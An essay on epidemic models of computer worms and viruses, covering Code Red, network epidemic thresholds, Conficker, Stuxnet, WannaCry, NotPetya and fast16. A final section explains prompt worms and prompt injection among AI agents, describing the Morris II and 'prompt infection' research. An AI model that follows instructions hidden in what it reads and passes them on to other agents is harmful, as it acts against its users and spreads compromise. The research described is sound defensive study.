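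Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted, because about 1 percent of the paths between vulnerable computers avoided all of them. An infected computer that would find 30 victims an hour on an open network still finds one about every three hours through those paths, enough for infections to grow a thousandfold in a day. If nobody cleans the infected machines, reacting early cannot make up for the unprotected paths.

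### Why the equations carried over

The fact of analogy, in Norton's sense, is that the rate of new infections is proportional to the number of infected hosts multiplied by the share of hosts still susceptible. In a human population this is an approximation, since people mostly meet family, colleagues and neighbors. For Code Red it follows from the worm's instructions for picking addresses. Uchida (2012), in *Discrete Modeling of the Worm Spread with Random Scanning*, started from random scanning and derived equations with an exact relationship to the SIR model. The same result could have been reached without any knowledge of epidemiology, so the analogy saved work but the conclusion does not depend on it.

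Treating K as constant also assumes that the method of infection is fixed. Every copy of Code Red used the same flaw, at about the same rate until congestion and people's responses changed it. A patch therefore gave lasting protection against every copy. In this respect the SIR model suits these worms better than it suits influenza, which changes enough to infect people again. The calculation did not require worms to have anything like a cell, an immune system, an incubation period or a mutation rate.

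Of these conditions, random contact fails most easily. During the August outbreak, some commentators explained Code Red with a model in which infections travel along the links of an uneven network. Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, replied that the model might suit older computer viruses but not this worm, since any infected web server could reach any other directly. Yet Code Red II, an unrelated worm released the same month, sent only one probe in eight to a fully random address and the rest to addresses near its own. It exploited the same software flaw, but Staniford and colleagues found its spread much harder to model because they would have needed to know how vulnerable computers were clustered.

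## Why old computer viruses persisted: epidemic thresholds on networks

A random-scanning worm such as Code Red can reach any vulnerable computer directly. Most computer viruses of the 1980s and early 1990s could spread only between computers whose users exchanged floppy disks or files. Researchers who applied the epidemic equations to these viruses found that many survived for years while infecting very few computers, which the standard models could hardly explain.

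### Long lives at low prevalence

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM began modeling computer viruses as epidemics in 1991, using the SIS model. *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) compared this kind of model with six years of reports from several hundred thousand PCs at large companies.

In the SIS model, a virus dies out if its R0 is below 1. If its R0 is above 1, it spreads until a share 1 − 1/R0 of all computers is infected, which is 80 percent for an R0 of 5. Real viruses rarely behaved this way. Fewer than 10 percent of the thousands of known viruses for DOS, the usual PC operating system of the time, had ever been found in a real incident. Those that spread took months or years to become common, and even the most widespread infected only a small percentage of computers.

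In *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) measured how long computer viruses lasted, using 50 months of reports from the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*. They sorted 814 viruses into file viruses, which infect programs, boot viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, and macro viruses, which infect documents. Many viruses disappeared within two months. After that, the number of surviving boot and macro viruses fell by 63 percent every 14 months, and the number of surviving file viruses fell by the same percentage every six to nine months. At the slower rate, 18 percent of the viruses that survived the early drop were still around two years later, although antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks.

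Such long lives suggest an R0 well above 1, but the low prevalence suggests otherwise. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's later review, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, puts the typical prevalence of a surviving virus at about one computer in 1,000 or less. In the SIS model this requires:

R0 = 1 / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 1.001

A virus with an R0 of 1.1 would already infect 9 percent of computers, and one with an R0 of 0.99 would die out. It is very unlikely that hundreds of viruses by different authors all had R0 values in such a narrow range.

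Kephart and White had offered two other explanations in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993). People exchange software mostly within small circles, so a virus keeps reaching computers it has already infected, which slows its spread. In well-protected companies, staff who found a virus on one machine also checked the machines around it, a response Kephart and White called a "kill signal".

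Kephart and White's figures support this for companies. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* reports that the average incident involved 3.4 PCs while the companies were introducing antivirus software, training and central reporting, and 1.6 PCs in 1991, once these measures were in place. If an incident starts with one infected PC and each infected PC infects R others on average, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. An average of 3.4 implies an R of about 0.7, and 1.6 implies about 0.4. The true values were somewhat higher, because the averages include incidents in which staff caught the virus before it infected any PC.

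Viruses could not sustain themselves inside these companies and kept arriving from outside. Some, such as Stoned, were becoming more common in the wider world, so their R0 there must have been above 1. The companies' good defenses do not explain why these viruses remained so rare there.

### A threshold for uneven networks

The standard equations assume that every computer has about the same number of contacts. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought viruses spread on a network more like the Internet, which researchers had recently described as scale-free. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links is proportional to a negative power of k, for example 1/k³. Most nodes have few links, but a small number, called hubs, have very many.

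Let ρₖ be the infected share of the computers that have k links. Let β be the rate at which an infected computer infects any one neighbor, divided by the rate at which infected computers recover. Finally, let Θ be the chance that a link leads to an infected computer. With time measured in average infection lengths, the SIS equation for computers with k links is:

ρₖ′ = βk(1 − ρₖ)Θ − ρₖ

The first term stands for new infections. It contains k because a computer with more links has more chances to catch the virus. The second term stands for recoveries. When the two balance, ρₖ no longer changes, and:

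ρₖ = βkΘ / (1 + βkΘ)

To find Θ, suppose we follow a link chosen at random. It is more likely to lead to a hub than to any particular ordinary computer, because many more links end at the hub. If P(k) is the share of computers with k links and ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links, the link leads to a computer with k links with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. The chance that it leads to an infected computer is therefore:

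Θ = Σ kP(k)ρₖ / ⟨k⟩

While the virus is rare, βkΘ is small and ρₖ is close to βkΘ. Putting this into the last equation gives:

Θ ≈ β × (⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩) × Θ

Here ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared numbers of links. If β⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is above 1, a small amount of infection produces more than itself and the virus spreads. If it is below 1, the virus dies out. The epidemic threshold is therefore the value of β given in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks*:

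β = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

The number of links a computer has affects both its chance of catching the virus and how many others it infects. While the virus is rare, a computer with ten times as many links as another is about ten times as likely to be infected, and it then infects about ten times as many others.

Suppose that links are placed at random among 10,000 computers, of which 9,900 have 4 links each and 100 are hubs with 104 links each. The mean number of links is 5 and the mean of the squares is 124, so the threshold is 5/124, or about 0.04. If every computer had 5 links, the threshold would be 5/25, or 0.2. The hubs are only 1 percent of the computers, but because of them a virus can spread at about a fifth of the infection rate it would need if all computers had the same number of links.

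### Why the threshold tends to zero

In a scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, the largest hubs gain more links as the network grows. The mean number of links per node approaches a finite value, but the mean of the squared number of links increases without limit, so the epidemic threshold tends to zero. In an infinitely large network of this kind, a virus could persist however slowly it spread.

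Real networks are finite. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani mostly studied the Barabási–Albert network, which grows as new nodes preferentially link to nodes that already have many links. If each new node makes three links, nodes have 6 links on average, and the largest hub in a network of N nodes has about 3√N. The threshold is then roughly 2/(3 ln N). The last column of the table gives the share of computers that defenders would have to immunize at random to stop a virus with a β of 0.25.

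| Network | Links of the largest hub | Threshold | Immune share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every computer has 6 links | 6 | 0.167 | 33% |
| Scale-free, 10,000 computers | 300 | 0.072 | 71% |
| Scale-free, 1 million computers | 3,000 | 0.048 | 81% |
| Scale-free, 100 million computers | 30,000 | 0.036 | 86% |

The threshold approaches zero very slowly here, halving as the network grows from 10,000 to 100 million computers. In practice, the gap between the first row and the others matters more than the limit for an infinite network, and the gap is wider when the exponent is smaller. According to calculations in the 2002 review, a network with an exponent of about 2.5 can have a tenth of the threshold of a uniform network, even if its hubs have no more than a few hundred links.

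This theory also allows prevalence to be low without β having to be just above the threshold. In the Barabási–Albert network with three links per new node, the infected share is approximately 2e^(−1/(3β)) when β is small. A β of 0.044 gives one infected computer in 1,000, and is high enough for the virus to persist in a network of 100 million computers. If β were 25 percent higher, about one computer in 200 would be infected. In a uniform network, the same increase would raise the infected share from one computer in 1,000 to one in five.

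The simulated viruses also died out in the same pattern as the real ones, with an early drop followed by a steady decline. A virus in a finite network can die out by chance if every infected computer recovers before it infects another, and this takes longer on average in a larger network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that they had solved the puzzle.

### Immunizing hubs

Immunizing computers at random works poorly on an uneven network, because most of the immunized computers have few links and would have infected few others. In the small example above, a virus with a β of 0.2 is at five times the threshold, so defenders choosing at random have to immunize 80 percent of the computers, as they would for an R0 of 5 in the basic models.

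Immunizing the 100 hubs instead, just 1 percent of the computers, would stop the virus. About a fifth of all link ends belong to hubs, so the ordinary computers would be left with 3.2 usable links on average, and β⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ would fall from 5.0 to about 0.7, below the epidemic threshold.

In simulations of up to a million nodes with a β of 0.25, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found a smaller but still large advantage for targeted immunization. On a nearly uniform network, immunizing 38.5 percent of nodes at random ended the infection. On the scale-free network, the infection declined slowly as random immunization increased, and they found no share short of 100 percent that would reliably end it in a large enough network. Immunizing the best-connected 16 percent or so of nodes did end it. Their approximate formula gives only 7 percent, so the theory is better for ranking the two strategies than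 for setting a vaccination target. In a simulation on a 6,313-node map of the real Internet, immunizing a random quarter of the nodes reduced prevalence by less than half.

Defenders seldom have a map of the whole network, but they can still find many hubs by picking computers at random and immunizing one random neighbor of each. In the example, a randomly picked computer is a hub 1 percent of the time, but a neighbor reached through a random link is a hub 21 percent of the time.

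Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also applied the result to people, recommending that campaigns against sexually transmitted diseases concentrate on those with the most partners. In both cases, links are unevenly distributed, so an infection reaches hubs sooner and leaves them by more routes, which supports the recommendation. But epidemiologists already knew that uneven contacts lower the threshold, and had long divided populations into groups by number of partners.

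### The largest hub

The formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ uses only the number of links each computer has, not which computers they connect. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, expands a paper they presented in 2003 and derives a threshold that accounts for the whole pattern of links. If every node is given a number, and each number is repeatedly replaced with the sum of its neighbors' numbers, then after many repetitions the total grows by a fixed factor per step on average. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table recording which nodes are linked. The growth of a rare infection follows the same rule, multiplied by β, so the threshold is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

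The two formulas give very different thresholds for a star-shaped network, in which one hub has 10,000 neighbors with no other links. A number on the hub passes to all 10,000 neighbors in one step, and their sum returns to the hub in the next. The number grows 10,000-fold in two steps, an average of 100-fold per step, so the eigenvalue is 100 and the threshold is 0.01. The older formula gives 0.0002, which is 50 times too low. Chakrabarti and his co-authors simulated infections on the star and five other networks, and on all six the infection died out below the new threshold and survived above it. One network was a map of 11,461 separately run parts of the Internet, with an average of 5.7 links each. Its largest eigenvalue is about 75, so a virus could persist with a β of only 0.013, compared with 0.175 if all the nodes had the same number of links.

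The eigenvalue also affects which computer is best to immunize. If a single computer joins two tightly knit groups, immunizing it can lower the eigenvalue more than immunizing the best-connected member of either group, even if it has few links. In an example from Chakrabarti and colleagues, immunizing the joining computer lowers the eigenvalue twice as much, but still by less than half a percent, so immunizing either computer alone achieves little.

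Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, used the eigenvalue to correct the explanation that Pastor-Satorras had given nine years earlier. On most scale-free networks, they found, the threshold of the SIS model depends on the largest hub. During one infection, a hub with kmax neighbors infects about β × kmax of them, if β is small. Each of these has a chance of about β of infecting the hub again before it recovers. The hub and its neighbors can therefore keep the virus going by themselves if β² × kmax is above 1:

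β > 1/√kmax

In the table's network of a million computers, the largest hub has 3,000 links, so this threshold is about 0.018 instead of 0.048. Even without a power law, the threshold tends to zero on any network with fixed links whose largest hub keeps growing as the network gets larger. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras confirmed this in simulations with an exponent of 4.5, for which the older formula gives a threshold that stays well above zero. The older formula still applies only for exponents between 2 and 2.5.

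The hub can keep the virus going because it can be infected repeatedly. In the SIR model it becomes immune once it recovers, so it cannot do this. In SIR simulations with an exponent of 4.5, the threshold was close to 0.31, as the older kind of theory predicts, and not between 0.06 and 0.11, as the size of the largest hub would suggest. According to eWeek, the biologist Alun Lloyd had made a related objection, that the 2001 paper assumes an infected computer can be reinfected. With an exponent of 3 or less, the SIR threshold vanishes too, so a slow virus can still cause an outbreak, but the outbreak ends as computers become immune. The explanation for long survival therefore holds only if users clean their computers without protecting them against reinfection.

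Castellano and Pastor-Satorras thought their result had little relevance to real diseases, because it depends on a hub keeping the same neighbors, and people change their contacts quickly. Email address books change more slowly, so the result may be more relevant to computer viruses.

A virus can persist around one hub without being common elsewhere. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras argued that the hub eventually spreads the infection to a fixed share of the whole network. But Mata and Ferreira (2014), in *Multiple transitions of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model on complex networks*, simulated networks with degree exponents above 3 and found several thresholds in the same network. At the thresholds that tend to zero as the network grows, the infection stayed within a vanishingly small part of the network. It became established in a fixed share of all nodes only above another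 threshold, which did not tend to zero. If they are right, "no threshold" means only that a slow virus can survive somewhere in these networks.

### Did the viruses travel on such networks?

The theory explains the low prevalence of old viruses only if they spread on scale-free networks, which is doubtful for many of them. In 1995 the ten most common viruses in IBM's data were all boot viruses, which spread when people start computers from infected floppy disks. Boot viruses were also among the longest-lived in the *Virus Bulletin* data, but the structure of the Internet is little guide to who lends disks to whom. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued that all three groups of viruses probably spread on scale-free networks because they disappeared in the same pattern. This is weak evidence, since any group of viruses with a constant chance of disappearing each month would show that pattern.

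Computers were also changing too fast for a model with a fixed β. White and his co-authors recount that Brain, one of the first PC viruses, infected only floppy disks and nearly disappeared as people began to start their computers from hard disks. File viruses caused about half of all incidents in 1992 and very few three years later. The IBM group attributed such changes mainly to new machines and operating systems, not to antivirus software. A virus could therefore disappear because computers had changed, regardless of the network's structure.

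*Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) examined four networks on which viruses and worms actually spread and found no power law in any of them.

| Network | Who is linked | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | Any two computers that can communicate | Nearly the same for all |
| Administrator accounts | Computers that share an administrator | Four separate clusters of values |
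| Address books | Each user and the people listed in that user's address book (a one-way link) | Uneven, but no power law |
| Email traffic | Users who recently exchanged email | Uneven, but no power law |

Targeting hubs for immunization would have no particular advantage in the first two networks. Preventing an epidemic would require immunizing the best-connected 10 percent of users in the address-book network and 87 percent in the email network. Another study of email, cited in the 2002 review, found that the number of links did follow a power law, so email networks may differ between organizations.

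The same computers can belong to several of these networks, and a worm's author decides which one the worm uses. An email virus that takes addresses from address books, for example, spreads on a different network from one that searches old messages for them. If defenders protected the hubs of one network, worm authors could switch to another. The links among computers therefore depend partly on the worm, whereas Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's calculations treat them as fixed. The same caution applies to AI agents that can choose whom to contact.

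Balthrop and his co-authors preferred throttling, a defense that works on any network. It limits how many new machines a computer may contact in a given time. The Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 new web servers a second, while ordinary users contact at most about one. A limit of one per second would slow the worm 400-fold, so a day's spread would take more than a year, and ordinary users would hardly notice. Throttling lowers β directly, so defenders do not need to know where the hubs are. It would do little against a virus that already spreads as slowly as ordinary traffic, and it would be less effective if only some computers used it.

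Researchers also disagree about how common scale-free networks are. Broido and Clauset (2019) tested networks from many fields and found clear power laws to be rare, while other researchers reply that their definition was too strict. The dispute has limited bearing on viruses, because a network can have a low threshold without a power law. The small example of 100 hubs and 9,900 ordinary computers has no power law, yet its threshold is a fifth of the uniform network's. Anyone with a map of a finite network can calculate its largest eigenvalue without deciding which curve fits the links best. A power law matters mainly for predicting the threshold of a network much larger than the one measured.

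### Neglected machines

Old viruses may also have persisted because some people never looked for them. In early 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would erase hard disks on March 6. People bought antivirus programs and checked their computers, and virus reports reached a record in the two weeks before March 6. Most of the reports were of other viruses, and users found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. White and his co-authors concluded that these infections had gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

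Neglect by a few users can produce low prevalence without any special network structure. Suppose one computer in 200 belongs to somebody who never checks for viruses, and these people exchange software mostly with one another. If a virus has an R0 of 1.25 in this group, a fifth of the group is infected, or one in 1,000 of all computers. Even if R0 is 5, only one in 250 of all computers is infected. This would fit Kephart and White's observation that viruses could not sustain themselves in well-run companies but kept arriving from elsewhere.

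The best evidence on neglect comes from a later worm, Conficker, which appeared in November 2008. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. The worm turned off Windows updates and antivirus programs. Infected machines checked a new list of web addresses every day for instructions, so defenders worked out the lists and took control of the addresses. This largely cut the worm's creators off from the infected machines and let researchers count the machines that connected.

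Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analyzed these records for 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after Conficker appeared. At the peak, usually around the end of 2010, the median country had about one infected machine per 1,000 broadband subscribers. This is an undercount, because it includes only machines that called in during an average hour. Even so, Conficker persisted for years at low prevalence, and its first version found victims by scanning Internet addresses, a method that does not depend on hubs.

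After the peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, and with no new infections, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to dwindle to one. A virus with an R0 below 1 can therefore survive for decades if enough machines caught it earlier and their owners do nothing.

The owners of the remaining infected machines seem to have been unusual. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of vulnerable versions of Windows, so these owners were less likely than others to replace or upgrade their machines. After allowing for how many people used Windows XP and Vista, the researchers found that differences in software piracy and general IT development accounted for 78 percent of the variation in peak infection among countries. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as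 high as countries with low piracy. Users of pirated copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the software.

Six countries had national centers that helped Internet providers notify and assist the owners of infected machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centers sped up the cleanup of Conficker. Providers may have ignored the worm because its creators no longer controlled it. Two North American providers that notified their customers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

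Those reinfections complicate the explanation because the daily counts measure only the balance between new infections and cleanups. A 37 percent decline could mean slow cleanup with no new infections, or faster cleanup with many new infections. Asghari and his co-authors tried the SIR model but preferred a simple curve of growth and decline, partly because different combinations of infection and recovery rates fitted some countries equally well.

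Neglect also cannot explain why Stoned became more common in the early 1990s. That growth required an R0 above 1, which uneven networks may have helped it reach. But a long decline like Conficker's can happen without hubs, and immunizing hubs would not clean the machines of people who ignore warnings. Asghari and colleagues recommended installing security updates automatically by default, including on unlicensed copies of Windows.

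## Stuxnet: a worm built for one target

Stuxnet exploited one of the same Windows flaws as Conficker. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm in June 2010. It infected about 100,000 computers, but its creators wanted to damage machinery at a single site, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The two most detailed studies are *Stuxnet Dossier*, by the security company Symantec (updated February 2011), and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems.

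### Slow damage

Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spun at 63,000 revolutions per minute. Small industrial computers called controllers set the speed. About once a month, Stuxnet made the controllers change it, alternately raising it to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes and lowering it almost to zero before bringing it back up. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass can break it.

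Langner concluded that the attackers meant to wear out the centrifuges gradually rather than wreck them all at once. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in stock, so it could have replaced them after a single mass failure, and its engineers would have looked for the cause. Repeated unexplained breakages would instead make the engineers doubt their own competence. Langner points to the United States as the source of the worm, and notes that American officials talked to the *New York Times* about the operation.

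Slow damage is also hard to measure from outside. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that up to 10 percent of these centrifuges, or 400 out of 4,000, could fail in a normal year. Production of enriched uranium rose in the winter of 2009–2010. Langner estimated that the worm set Iran's program back two years, but he had no information on how many controllers it had reached.

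### How Stuxnet recognized Natanz

Stuxnet searched each infected computer for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. If it found the software, it checked any controller the computer connected to. The controller had to be a particular model and run at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The worm then monitored the converters for about 13 days and began its sabotage only if they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The centrifuges at Natanz normally spun at 63,000 revolutions per minute, or 1,050 per second, well inside that range. Water systems and gas pipelines also use frequency converters, but Stuxnet did not sabotage a plant that failed any of these tests.

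Stuxnet still affected computers that weren't its target. The tests kept its sabotage routine from running at other factories, but the worm still hid its files on the computers it infected, tried to get around antivirus programs and contacted its authors' servers. Through those servers, the authors could run any program they liked on an infected computer. Symantec saw no sign that they sent additional programs, but only their own restraint prevented them from doing so.

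### Limits on spread

The earliest known version could infect only computers with the Siemens software, because it traveled inside that software's project files. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it was in circulation by November 2007. The versions of 2009 and 2010 also spread through USB drives and local networks to ordinary Windows computers. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their direct access to people who worked at the plant and needed a worm that could reach it on its own. The wider spread made bystander infections and discovery more likely, and the later versions contained several limits.

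| Limit | What it left open |
|---|---|
| A copy on a USB drive erased itself after infecting three computers | One computer could infect any number of drives |
| A computer infected drives for only 21 days | Each newly infected computer had 21 days of its own |
| The worm never tried random Internet addresses | Remote-access links join local networks in different countries |
| The worm stopped running after 24 June 2012 | It had three years to spread first |

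The cap on USB drives sounds strict, but it did not keep R0 below 1. If each infected computer passes the worm to just one drive, and that drive infects three more computers, R0 is 3. Ten rounds of infection then produce:

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 computers

The cap of three computers per drive would have ended the outbreak on its own only if each infected computer had infected, on average, less than a third of a drive in three weeks. The cap also had no effect on spread over local networks.

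The stop date was a much firmer limit, because it applied to every copy at once. Conficker had no such date and persisted for years. But Stuxnet's date applied only to Windows computers. Langner points out that the worm could not remove code it had already put on a controller, so even its creators could not have stopped the sabotage there.

### Ten first infections

Symantec began monitoring traffic to the servers that controlled Stuxnet in July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, some 60 percent of them in Iran. The true total was higher because computers without an Internet connection could not contact the servers, and Iran blocked the traffic in August.

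Each copy of Stuxnet also carried a list of the computers it had passed through, much like a contact-tracing record. Symantec used the lists in 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's report *Stuxnet* (2014) identified the five organizations from the same kind of record. Four were most likely industrial automation companies, and the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges.

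Stuxnet's ten initial infections spread very unequally. The version released in March 2010 started from one computer at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan, and accounts for 69 percent of the traced infections, or about 8,300. The other nine averaged about 400 each. The attackers infected Behpajooh on two other occasions, but the worm hardly spread either time, even though the May version was almost identical to the March one. Kaspersky found that in April the March version had reached a network that probably belonged to Iran's largest steelmaker, whose connections to dozens of other companies likely explain the difference. The samples are few and unevenly selected, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern resembles diseases in which a few people cause most of the infections.

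Kaspersky thought that errors or design flaws had let the worm escape onto the Internet and that its creators had lost control of it. Langner rejects the popular version of this story, in which an engineer's laptop caught the worm from a controller at Natanz and released it, because an infected controller contained only the sabotage code, which could not infect a laptop. He also argues that the creators expected the worm to reach outsiders, since they had it report the name and address of each infected computer. Langner is more convincing about how the worm got out, because Symantec's analysis also shows that it spread only through drives, shared files and local networks. But the creators did lose some control when Iran blocked the servers they used to track the worm and send it new instructions.

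### Across the air gap

An air gap physically separates a network from the Internet and from other networks. The computers that program industrial controllers are often air-gapped, but engineers still have to bring them new files. Symantec thought that Stuxnet made the final step to these computers on a USB drive. Langner thinks that contractors brought it in on drives and laptops, which were far less secure than the plant, and later carried it to their other clients. Both inferred the route from the worm's design, not from records at Natanz.

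The people who carried Stuxnet did not know they had it and were moving files for their own reasons. The worm was therefore still self-propagating, just as influenza is when travelers take it to another country. An air gap removes the cable between two networks, but the networks are still linked if people regularly carry data across. Boot viruses had spread the same way on floppy disks twenty years earlier.

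Because of the air gap, the attackers could not count on sending commands to a computer inside the plant, so they had to put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm beforehand. Infected computers on a local network could pass newer versions to one another. This gave the attackers a slow way to change the worm's behavior after release, which Morris did not have with his 1988 worm.

### WannaCry's accidental switch

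On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding payment to restore them. It spread by exploiting a Windows flaw with EternalBlue, an attack tool that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already released a patch for newer versions of Windows, but many computers lacked it, including some in Britain's National Health Service.

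That afternoon the security researcher Marcus Hutchins ran a copy of WannaCry on an isolated test system and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered it, as he routinely did with such domains to count infections. According to his account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), a colleague then told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. When he blocked the test system's access to the domain, the worm encrypted the system's files. The tests showed that WannaCry quit if it could reach the domain. According to TechCentral, about 200,000 systems contacted the domain within an hour.

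Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to hinder researchers. Some test systems answer every request for a web address, even one that does not exist, so an answer from an unregistered domain would reveal that somebody was studying the worm. Once the domain was registered, every copy that could reach it got an answer and quit. A rule Morris had written to defeat defenders also backfired, but by making his worm multiply too fast.

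Registering a domain that the WannaCry worm checked stopped copies of it remotely, and epidemiologists have no comparable way to stop every influenza virus. But the remedy worked only against copies with that domain in their code, on computers that could reach it. Hutchins warned that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again, and he urged people to install the patch. Three days after the outbreak began, Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample that checked a different domain, which the company's researchers had also registered.

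### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data even if they paid. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and said it was part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine.

NotPetya combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. After infecting one unpatched computer, it could use an administrator's password to enter patched ones. Patching had made computers immune to Code Red, but it did not protect a computer from NotPetya if another computer on the network held a password that gave access to it.

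*NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes what happened to the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. The company's global network had few internal barriers, and within minutes the worm was disabling offices and ports in other countries. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect everything. Maersk also lost nearly all of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that decide who may use which system. Each could be restored from the others, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. Like Fouchier's estimate of laboratory risk, the plan was based on failures being independent, when one event could cause them all. Maersk was able to recover because one controller survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office and created an accidental air gap.

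Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread far beyond their targets, but Stuxnet tested every controller it found before damaging anything. NotPetya's developers chose a Ukrainian starting point, and the worm then damaged whatever it could enter, including computers at the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom. They may have welcomed some of the foreign damage, since Steinberg and colleagues think Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. If so, "without human intent" describes how NotPetya copied itself, but only part of the harm it caused.

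A White House assessment put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. These figures are hard to reconcile because Merck, FedEx, Maersk and the food company Mondelēz together lost more than $1.7 billion, which would leave less than $300 million for all other victims outside Ukraine. ESET's figure may reflect the number of infections, not their cost. Some of the harm was not financial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) describes a Pennsylvania hospital system that lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week.

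### Studying a worm's rules

Stuxnet served a precise goal set by the people who wrote it. The earliest version attacked the valves that controlled gas pressure in the centrifuges, and it depended on a particular arrangement of machines. Iran later changed that arrangement, which, according to Langner, would have made the attack useless. The worm had no way to devise another attack, so people had to write a new one.

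For the same reason, anyone with a copy could work out what Stuxnet would do. Langner and his team downloaded one and spent three years analyzing it. Symantec's analysis helped Microsoft find and fix flaws that the worm exploited, and by mid-October 2010 Microsoft had patched three of the four it had not known about. Symantec also found that Stuxnet would not install itself on a computer whose settings contained the number 19790509 in a certain place. A defender could protect a computer against the versions Symantec analyzed by entering that number there. A hazard that chose its own actions could drop such a rule once defenders began to use it.

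A copy of a malicious program is useful only if somebody recognizes it. An unknown person submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it until years later. Researchers took even longer with fast16, a 2005 program that spread across networks and subtly falsified engineering calculations, and published their analysis in April 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says that it was deployed against Iran and is probably American. Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear*, reports that it was probably meant to delay the nuclear program. Paganini, in *Fast16*, quotes the analysts, who call it the first operation of its kind and date it at least five years before Stuxnet. That gap is too large if it is measured from the start of work on Stuxnet, which McDonald and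 his co-authors found may have begun by November 2005. Because fast16's instructions had not changed in two decades, researchers could still determine which calculations it was built to corrupt.

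## Prompts that copy themselves between AI agents

A prompt worm is a piece of text, often in ordinary English, that makes an AI agent carry out an instruction and pass the same text to other agents. It is harder to predict than Stuxnet or fast16 because its effect depends on how the model behind each agent responds. A text that spreads easily among agents using one model may fail on another.

A model receives its owner's instructions, the emails it opens and the web pages it reads as one stream of text. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) explain in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that models cannot reliably tell instructions they should follow from material they should only read. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in something an agent will read, which is called prompt injection. If those instructions also lead the agent to repeat them where another agent will read them, the text is a replicator.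 The agent both follows the text and copies it, as von Neumann's automaton does with its description. Such a worm needs no flaw in the computer's operating system, because the agent already has permission to read, write and send messages.

### Morris II and prompt infection

In 2024 Stav Cohen and two colleagues built a demonstration worm called Morris II, named after the worm of 1988. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that they tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when drafting a reply. An infected message caused the model to copy it into the reply, and the recipient's assistant then stored that copy. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* notes that all this took place in a laboratory.

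Lee and Tiwari described "prompt infection" the same year. Their malicious prompts passed between AI agents working together on a task within a single system, so one compromised agent could compromise the rest. They proposed tagging AI-written text so that other agents would not treat it as instructions. McHugh and colleagues regard Morris II as the next step because it crossed from one user's system to another's.

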